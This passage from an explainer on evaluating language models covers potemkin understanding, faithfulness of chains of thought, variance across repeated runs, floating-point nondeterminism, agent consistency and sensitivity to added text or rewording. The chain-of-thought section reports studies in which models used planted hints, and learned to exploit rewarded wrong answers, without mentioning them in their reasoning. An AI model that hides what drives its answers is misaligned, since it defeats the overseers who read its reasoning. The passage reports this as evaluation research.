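The opposite approach is to ask a model to explain a concept and then use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, write and edit examples of the same concepts.

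In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Its main measure, the potemkin rate, is based on how often a model misapplies a concept it has defined correctly. The average rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them.

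The paper argues that an exam for people can be short because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions rule those out. A model that misunderstands concepts in ways people do not can pass the same exam without understanding them. A benchmark made of questions written for people has this weakness even if its answer key is correct and has not leaked.

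Definitions are common in training data, so a correct one is weak evidence that a model understands a concept. Students also recite definitions they cannot apply. A mistake in a poem could come from difficulty with sounds rather than a misunderstanding of rhyme schemes. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and most were not reasoning models, so the rates don't show how often current models make these mistakes. Defining a concept and applying it still need separate tests.

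### Whether the written steps explain the answer

A final answer gives little evidence of how a model reached it, so it helps to grade the chain of thought as well. This would catch a response in which two mistakes cancel out. But checking the arithmetic finds only one of the several kinds of defect a chain of thought can have.

| Type of step | Meaning | Example from Mara's question | How to test for it |
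|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The step is false or does not follow. | "7 × 12 = 82" | Check the step. |
| Unfaithful | The step misrepresents what determined the answer. | The model took 69 from a note in the prompt but presents a calculation as its source. | Change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. |
| Unneeded | The model would have given the same answer without the step. | "69 + 15 = 84, so the answer is right." | Remove the step and see whether the answer changes. |

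A step can be correct and still be unfaithful. If the model took 69 from a note but wrote 84 − 15 = 69 as its working, a grader who reads only the text would give it full marks because the arithmetic is correct.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested for this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

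The researchers also trained models in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to do this almost every time. But in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought, so an evaluator reading those chains would have had almost no warning of the behavior.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought can leave out a cause of the answer. It is weaker evidence about long problems, because a hint gives the answer away and the model can respond without writing any working. The written steps are more likely to influence the answer when the model cannot solve the problem without intermediate results. The method also works only for causes that researchers planted themselves, so it cannot find an unknown shortcut in an ordinary benchmark response.

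Wrong and unneeded steps are common even when the final answer is right. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the partial solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and checked each one with puzzle simulators. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately difficult puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late. Marking a response down for every wrong step would therefore penalise ordinary trial and error.

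*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested the effect of steps directly by giving models partial solutions to complete, some with steps missing or extra steps added. Neither change moved the accuracy of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by more than one percentage point. Both models were already right at least 98% of the time, so they may have been able to solve the problems without help. In one case where the partial solution contained an error, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the error and still reached the right answer.

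These experiments used steps that the researchers supplied, so they do not test whether a model's own steps are faithful. An evaluator could instead edit a step that the model wrote, for example by changing the 84 in the working for Mara's question to 94, and let the model continue. If it answers 79, the written number influenced the result. If it still answers 69, the model may have noticed and corrected the error, or it may have ignored the written steps. If the model mentions the correction, that might distinguish the two cases, but a model can also correct an error without mentioning it.

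## How answers vary between repeated runs

A model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Suppose model A always solves the same eight of ten questions and never solves the other two, while model B has a probability of 0.8 of solving each question on each attempt. Both average 80%. One answer from model A is enough for someone who knows which eight questions it can solve. Model B can fail on any question, but it will usually succeed if someone can check the answer and ask again.

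### Measuring repeated success

If pᵢ is the probability that a model solves question i on a single attempt, two measures separate these models:

pass@k = the average over questions of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = the average over questions of pᵢᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If model A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 80% on both measures with five attempts. If model B has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it scores 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, on pass@5 and 0.8⁵, or 33%, on pass^5.

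To cover the cases in between, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced G-Pass@k. It adds a threshold τ, the share of the k attempts that must succeed:

G-Pass@k(τ) = the average over questions of Σⱼ C(k, j) pᵢʲ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻ʲ

The sum runs from j = τk, rounded up, to j = k, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of k. At τ = 1 the measure equals pass^k, and when τ is low enough to require only one success, it equals pass@k.

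| Correct answers required out of 5 | τ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 33% |

Nobody knows pᵢ, the model's true chance of answering question i correctly, so researchers run each question n times and count the c correct answers. If they draw k of those n runs at random, all k are correct with probability C(c, k) / C(n, k), which estimates pass^k, and at least one is correct with probability 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which estimates pass@k. For a model that gets four of five runs right, the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring 4/5 would give 64%, and raising the observed success rate to the power k in this way overestimates pass^k on average.

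Liu and colleagues tested general models, models specialised in mathematics and reasoning models similar to OpenAI's o1 on sets of competition mathematics problems, running each question 48 times. They reported G-Pass@16 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and concluded that models have a lot of room to improve when scores take consistency into account.

Requiring a model to be right on every attempt lowers the scores of even very accurate models. A model that is right 98% of the time on every question has only a 72% chance of getting all 16 independent attempts at a question right, and a model that is right 80% of the time has a 3% chance. These scores are therefore comparable only when researchers use the same number of attempts (k) and the same threshold for how many must be right.

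### How much scores move

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every test 30 times. Its six tasks include programming, university science, a number puzzle and writing sonnets. It compared 12 models using a direct prompt, then ten reasoning strategies using one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as asking for written steps, taking a vote among several answers or searching through partial solutions.

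On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, a strategy called ReAct outscored its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, so a researcher who ran each strategy once would fail to find ReAct ahead about a quarter of the time. Among four models compared on the same task, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of runs. A version of *ReasonBENCH* for the 2026 ICLR conference, covering ten models, also reports that the variation was often large enough to change rankings.

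Averages over 30 runs are much steadier than single runs. Across all six tasks, the best strategy averaged 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.46, and the runner-up averaged 0.41, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.42. These intervals do not overlap, although the paper's text describes them as overlapping.

Potamitis and colleagues also broke down the variance in scores on individual questions. They could explain about three quarters of it, mostly by the difficulty of the questions and differences in how well each system handled each task or question. Overall differences between runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models.

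The analysis had already accounted for how well each system handles each question, so much of that remainder probably comes from systems answering the same question differently between runs. Such changes largely cancel out in an average, so a steady benchmark score is poor evidence that the individual answers are steady. On 1,000 questions, for example, model B's score would usually stay within 2.5 points of 80%, even though about 320 questions would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next.

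### Sampling and rounding

Repeated runs can vary for reasons other than sampling. When Potamitis and colleagues ran several strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, the scores at 0 varied about as much as those at 0.7, and sometimes more. They suggest that the remaining variation comes from the model providers' servers and from random choices built into the strategies, but they did not test these explanations. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average scores but did not reduce the variation. More reasoning effort used more tokens but did not reliably improve quality or consistency.

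In Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Some strategies for the game search through partial solutions and use a language model to judge which ones look promising. Replacing those judgements with exact ones raised the scores and made them more consistent between runs, so errors in the model's judgements were evidently affecting the final answers.

Rounding explains how the same model can give different answers at temperature 0. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.

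The number of requests that a server handles together can change a model's reply. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' observation that this also happens on servers without graphics processors.

Such a small difference matters when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware set-up. On another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The program therefore picked a different word on each set-up, and the rest of the answer could then diverge. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write long answers and their two most likely tokens are often nearly tied.

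Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They compared BF16 with FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds much less. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. The first two models listed are reasoning models.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
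|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

On AIME's 30 questions, 9.15 points is less than three questions. Average accuracy can also hide differences between set-ups. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the text of the first model's responses in BF16 diverged between set-ups for more than 90% of the questions, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Either many of the diverging responses reached the same answer, or the gains and losses cancelled out. In FP32, only 2.2% of the responses diverged.

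*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

Yuan and colleagues also averaged scores over many runs at a temperature of 0.7. They attribute most of the differences between set-ups to rounding, but their figures do not separate rounding from ordinary sampling. For the first model, averages of 64 runs on AIME varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37 points), and sampling alone would produce differences of roughly this size.

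They recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature 0. Because FP32 doubles memory use and running time, they also built a program that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Someone who uses a model through a company's service usually cannot switch it to FP32 or run it with this program.

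### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Models A and B make equally many mistakes, but A's are consistent and B's are not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias here has its statistical meaning, the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers fall from that average. The paper then defines error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

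error-incoherence = Σᵢ varianceᵢ / Σᵢ errorᵢ

Suppose each of the ten questions has two options. The right answer is the pair (1, 0), the wrong answer is (0, 1), and error is the squared distance between an answer and the right one. Model A's two failed questions each add 2 to its error, all from bias, for a total of 4. Model B's average answer is (0.8, 0.2), so each question adds 0.08 from bias and 0.32 from variance. Its total over ten questions is also 4, but 3.2 of that comes from variance. Error-incoherence is therefore 0 for model A and 0.8 for model B.

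For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split designed for probabilities, and found similar patterns with squared distances. A model with higher error-incoherence is not necessarily worse. If model B improved to a 0.9 probability of answering each question correctly, its error would halve, but its error-incoherence would rise to 0.9.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tests included GPQA science questions, SWE-bench programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Models write more on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the increase. The team checked this by splitting the responses to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly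 higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same.

When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so writing more does not necessarily make a model inconsistent. An unusually long response may instead be a sign that the model has become uncertain or is switching between approaches, but they did not study the mechanism.

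Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step, and found that increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance.

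On GPQA and MMLU, each sample came with different worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes in the input rather than from rerunning the same prompt. Errors in the benchmark also count as bias, because a model that reliably gives the right answer will be scored as consistently wrong if the answer key is wrong.

Combining answers from several runs reduces only inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. A majority vote over five attempts would raise model B's accuracy on the two-option questions from 80% to 94%, but would leave model A's at 80%.

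### Consistency in agents

Agents take many steps, so a small difference early on can change everything that follows. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web, running code and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks whose grading had been verified in earlier work.

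They measure outcome consistency as

C = the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so the measure describes repeatability rather than ability.

Consistency scores based on five runs tend to be slightly too high. Model B's true probability of success is 0.8, so it should score 0.36 on every task. Its expected score over five runs is 0.49, because it sometimes succeeds five times in a row by chance.

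Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, which produced a gap between pass@k and pass^k. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in how outcome consistency was calculated, which the published version corrects.

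Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But a weak agent that fails the same tasks every time also scores well on this measure, which could explain some of the result.

The team's overall reliability score combines consistency, how well an agent copes with faults and altered inputs, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The comparison covers only these two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

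The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could and attribute the remaining variation to effects such as rounding. These effects can't explain all of it, because reasoning models ran at their default settings, as their developers do not let users choose a temperature. Web pages and simulated customers may also respond differently from one run to the next. The results are a fair guide to how repeatable an agent is in use, but they don't reliably show how much of the variation comes from the model itself.

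### What agreement between answers can tell

If wrong answers vary more than right ones, repeated runs could help find errors without an answer key. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered 130 prompts, for a total of 520 prompt-model pairs. Fifty prompts came from GSM8K, 50 came from MMLU, and 30 set rules for the output, such as writing a sentence without digits.

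Each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers took the most common answer as its final one. They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the five runs that gave answer a. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0. A split of four to one gives 0.50, three to two gives 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61.

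Correct answers mostly had an entropy of 0, while wrong ones were spread around 0.5. The researchers measured this difference with AUC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, counting ties as half. AUC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.5 for guessing. GPT-4o made few errors, so its AUC is uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77).

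The type of task made a larger difference. The AUC was 0.96 for prompts with rules, 0.68 for GSM8K and 0.66 for MMLU. The 0.96 is the least useful of these figures because the "answer" for those prompts was whether the output followed the rule. A program had to check this for every response, so anyone who can measure the disagreement already knows which responses are wrong. On ordinary questions like those in GSM8K and MMLU, disagreement is a real but fairly weak warning of error.

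Agreement between runs can also be misleading. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on genes in lung cancer samples. In one task, the models had to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Riasat ran each model ten times at temperature 0 and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

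| Model | Similarity between its own runs | Similarity to the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three models listed the same genes in every run, but only Gemini's list matched the reference. GPT-5.2's list shared 5 of the 20 genes with the reference, and Claude's shared none.

The reference list is not the only reasonable answer. The models were instructed to consider both the strength of the statistical evidence and the size of the effect, but Riasat built the list from the statistical evidence alone. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instructions and weighed the two differently.

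Errors are clearer in other tasks in the study. In one, the models had to list every gene that met a strict threshold. No gene in the table did, so the correct response was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored 1.00, but Claude scored 0.00, so it must have named genes anyway. In a ranking task, Claude gave 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and such names recurred between runs. A failure this uniform might come from a problem in how the table reached the model. Even so, comparing the ten matching lists would not have revealed the failure.

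At temperature 0, repeated runs are nearly identical, so ten identical lists are little more evidence than one. Five matching answers at temperature 0.7, as in the experiment by Arana and colleagues, are better evidence because each run could have gone differently. They still cannot reveal an error that the model makes however the run goes. Exact repetition also cannot reveal an abrupt internal change, because the change would recur each time.

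## How answers change when irrelevant text is added or wording changes

Changing the input can expose weaknesses that repeating a question misses. A model that answers 69 to the question about Mara's pencils should still answer 69 if a page of nonsense precedes the question, or if "gives away" becomes "hands out". Two papers from 2026 draw nearly opposite conclusions from tests like these. The February paper finds that models become consistent on a task as they master it. The July paper finds that the average can stay steady even when results on individual questions change greatly.

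### Nonsense before the question

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, July 2026) tested models on benchmark questions with meaningless text placed in front of them. A program generated ten texts of 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) each by stringing together "words" of three to eight random letters. The study used 190 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA (which asks for short facts).

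Eight models answered every question 20 times on its own and twice after each of the ten texts, which also makes 20 answers. For question i, let sᵢ₀ be the model's success rate without added text and sᵢⱼ its success rate after text j. The change for that question is

Δᵢ = (1/10) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

The paper summarises these changes in two scores, which describe the model's answers rather than its internal processing. Instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions, so gains and losses both count. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

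Suppose a test has four questions, and adding nonsense text raises the success rate on one by 0.4, lowers it on another by 0.4 and doesn't change the other two. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is (0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2, and the degradation in the worst quarter of questions is 0.4.

Both scores would be positive by chance even if the nonsense had no effect. For example, if a model has a 50% success rate on a question with or without the nonsense, two sets of 20 answers will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. To estimate the effect of chance, Zhang and colleagues drew a simulated baseline and ten simulated "nonsense" groups from the answers to the plain question, calculated both scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then subtracted the average simulated scores from the measured ones. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced instability from 4.6 to 2.4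 points and worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0.

These are some of the corrected results, in percentage points except for accuracy:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
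| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of a model whose average accuracy stayed the same while its answers to individual questions changed. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro didn't change, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and its success rate on the worst-affected tenth never fell by more than 12.2 points.

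The highest instability score, 13.6, was for Gemini on GPQA, where accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so anyone comparing the averages would have noticed the effect. They would also have noticed the effect on DeepSeek's SimpleQA results, where most of the change was a loss.

The correction for chance is approximate, so the team also checked worst-tail degradation another way. They used half of the answers to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure how far scores on those questions fell. The drops were slightly larger than the corrected figures in all but one of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so sampling noise doesn't explain them.

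The instability score can miss changes because it averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value. A question that five texts make easier and five make harder can score zero.

### Which questions change

When nonsense text is added, different models usually start getting different questions wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes in performance was 0.00. For each pair of models, Zhang and colleagues also compared the tenth of questions on which each model was worst affected. The two lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.09, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists.

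On MMLU-Pro, the changes measured from two halves of one model's answers correlated at 0.60 to 0.87, so they are repeatable within a model. This makes it less likely that noisy measurements are hiding a real overlap between models in which questions are fragile. Nobody can find a model's fragile questions by reading the benchmark or by testing a different model.

A model's uncertainty, measured by how much its answers to the plain question varied from run to run, weakly predicted how much its answers changed when the question was altered. The correlation was 0.21 when the team used separate answers for the two measurements. Uncertainty did not predict whether a question would get easier or harder.

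One of GPT-5.4's errors suggests how nonsense text before a question can lead to a wrong answer. The question was to calculate 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from ten options. With and without the nonsense, the model began its reply by choosing option A, 19. Without the nonsense, it then got 20 in its explanation and changed its answer. With the nonsense, it wrote in its explanation that 11 + 9 = 19. A language model sorted GPT-5.4's errors on the questions that changed most, and classed 62% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro as calculation errors and 96% of those on SimpleQA as wrong facts.

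### Shorter texts and more reasoning

On MMLU-Pro, adding ten tokens of nonsense was enough to make GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 measurably unstable. Worst-tail degradation kept growing with length for GPT-5.4 but levelled off at around 100 tokens for GPT-5.5. The affected questions also changed with length. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, while those of 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08.

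Random web pages, random tokens and earlier questions with their answers also made GPT-5.4 unstable. The earlier questions caused the most instability, perhaps because they looked most like the task. This matters in practice because a model in a long conversation or an agent reading files nearly always has irrelevant text in its context.

For their main results, Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, used the lowest setting elsewhere, and asked for an answer with a brief explanation. When they raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, both scores fell sharply and came close to GPT-5.5's, although the model wrote only about 130 extra tokens per question. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation any further in either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes answered the wrong question or applied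 the wrong rule.

Asking for a chain of thought had a similar effect on GPT-4.1. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, where written steps help less because the model either recalls the fact or doesn't. The figures in the table therefore overstate the problem for a reasoning model in normal use, though some degradation remains.

### Different words for the same question

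Early studies found that wording and format had large effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which small format changes shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Mizrahi and colleagues, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

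Some of this variation came from the grading method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that varied the instructions and option labels. One common scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without using a written reply. Under that method, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded the written replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

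Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. That is convincing for average scores, which stayed steady, but not for individual questions. When people checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, the model's answers across all 12 templates were either all correct or all incorrect for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA questions. The model produced its most probable token each time, so sampling cannot explain why its answers to the other 48% were correct with some templates and incorrect with others.

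Rewording a question can change its meaning. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models and found that replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for rearranging sentences. But one of their examples changes the answer "Hierarchy of needs", Abraham Maslow's name for his psychological theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. For *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked whether each edit had changed the right answer. The effects of the edits depended heavily on the task. For example, changing capital letters substantially lowered performance when models had to find names in a text.

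Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested changes meant to preserve a question's meaning, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. Language models and human experts judged samples of the changed questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. A chain of thought helped Opus less than it had helped GPT-4.1 against nonsense, reducing the average loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Writing out the steps may help little when the question itself is damaged.

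*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences. The researchers had a language model reword questions from three benchmarks and used another model to discard versions that changed the correct answer. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions. It answered 38.2% of questions correctly in every wording and 99.2% correctly in at least one.

The 38.2% depends on the number of wordings, just as a score that requires success on every repeated run depends on the number of runs. A model with an independent 93% chance of success on each of 14 wordings would get only 36% of questions right in all of them, so the range alone is weak evidence of how fragile a model is.

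The loss from a single type of rewording is easier to interpret. Adding blank space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. The second figure may include faulty rewordings. In the paper's example, the original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another. The reworded version asks how much thinner it is, and Phi-4 replies that there is not enough information. If the 5 mm appeared nowhere else, Phi-4 was right. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the rewordings or the grading by hand.

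They also claim that better models remain just as sensitive to wording, because strong models lose more correct answers than they gain. But strong models have more correct answers to lose. Of the GSM8K questions each model originally got right, GPT-OSS-20B got 60% wrong under at least one rewording, and the much weaker Mistral-7B got 94% wrong. By this measure the stronger model is more robust, as one would expect from the February paper. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a related pattern across 132,000 prompt variations, in which prompts with higher average scores were also more stable.

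### Whether accurate models are consistent

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, February 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest dataset was IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise conditions. In the noise conditions, the prompt was left unchanged, the spaces between words were replaced, or 70 random characters were added at each end. The models had to give only a final answer.

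A question counts as consistent if all 24 answers are equivalent, whether or not they are right. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, where the models were right 95% to 97% of the time, 81% to 94% of the questions were consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that skill at a task is the main source of robustness, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

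They compare these figures with a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same success rate a on every question. The model would then get a question right in all 24 configurations with probability a²⁴. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. For IMDB, the baseline ranged from 33% to 54%, and the models seem far more consistent than they would be by chance.

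But no benchmark has questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model always classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and gets the other ten right half the time. Its accuracy is also 95%, yet it answers consistently on 90% of the reviews. That falls within the observed range for IMDB, even though this model has no special resistance to noise or rewording. The gap between the models and the baseline may therefore show only that errors cluster on hard questions.

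The method in *Brittlebench* separates these cases. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that a model gets right, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from answers that change between versions of one question. In the example with ten uncertain reviews, the changing answers contribute 0.025 of the 0.0475 total, or 53%. If every review had a 95% success rate, changing answers would contribute the whole total. Romanou and colleagues found that they contributed roughly half for most open-weight models and a little over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits, because the team ran each version once and could not separate the effect of the change from run-to-run variation. Real models therefore behave very differently from what the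 random baseline assumes.

Accuracy and consistency are strongly correlated partly because a model that is always right must always give the same answer. Most of the variation in accuracy is between very easy and very hard datasets, and models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model answered 78% of the questions consistently, compared with 56% for the smaller one.

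Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar trend in published results on questions about tables, which used a different measure of robustness. One exception was in a dataset on financial reports, where Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 4%, but the highest robustness, 63%. Like outcome consistency in agents, this measure counts a model that consistently fails as robust.

They also report that no single kind of change affected average accuracy much, and they treat the changes as interchangeable noise. The July results give a reason not to judge a change by its effect on the average.

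### Where the papers conflict

The two papers disagree partly because they measured different things. If a model has a 50% success rate on a question both with and without nonsense, Zhang and colleagues record no instability, but the model will almost never give 24 matching answers. The tests also differed in task difficulty and in the length of the added text. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make their strongest claims about tasks on which models are right at least 95% of the time. In the main runs of Zhang and colleagues, no model exceeded 82% on any benchmark, and the added text was about 150 times as long as the random strings Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used. A model could therefore be highly consistent on IMDB and still show large changes on GPQA.

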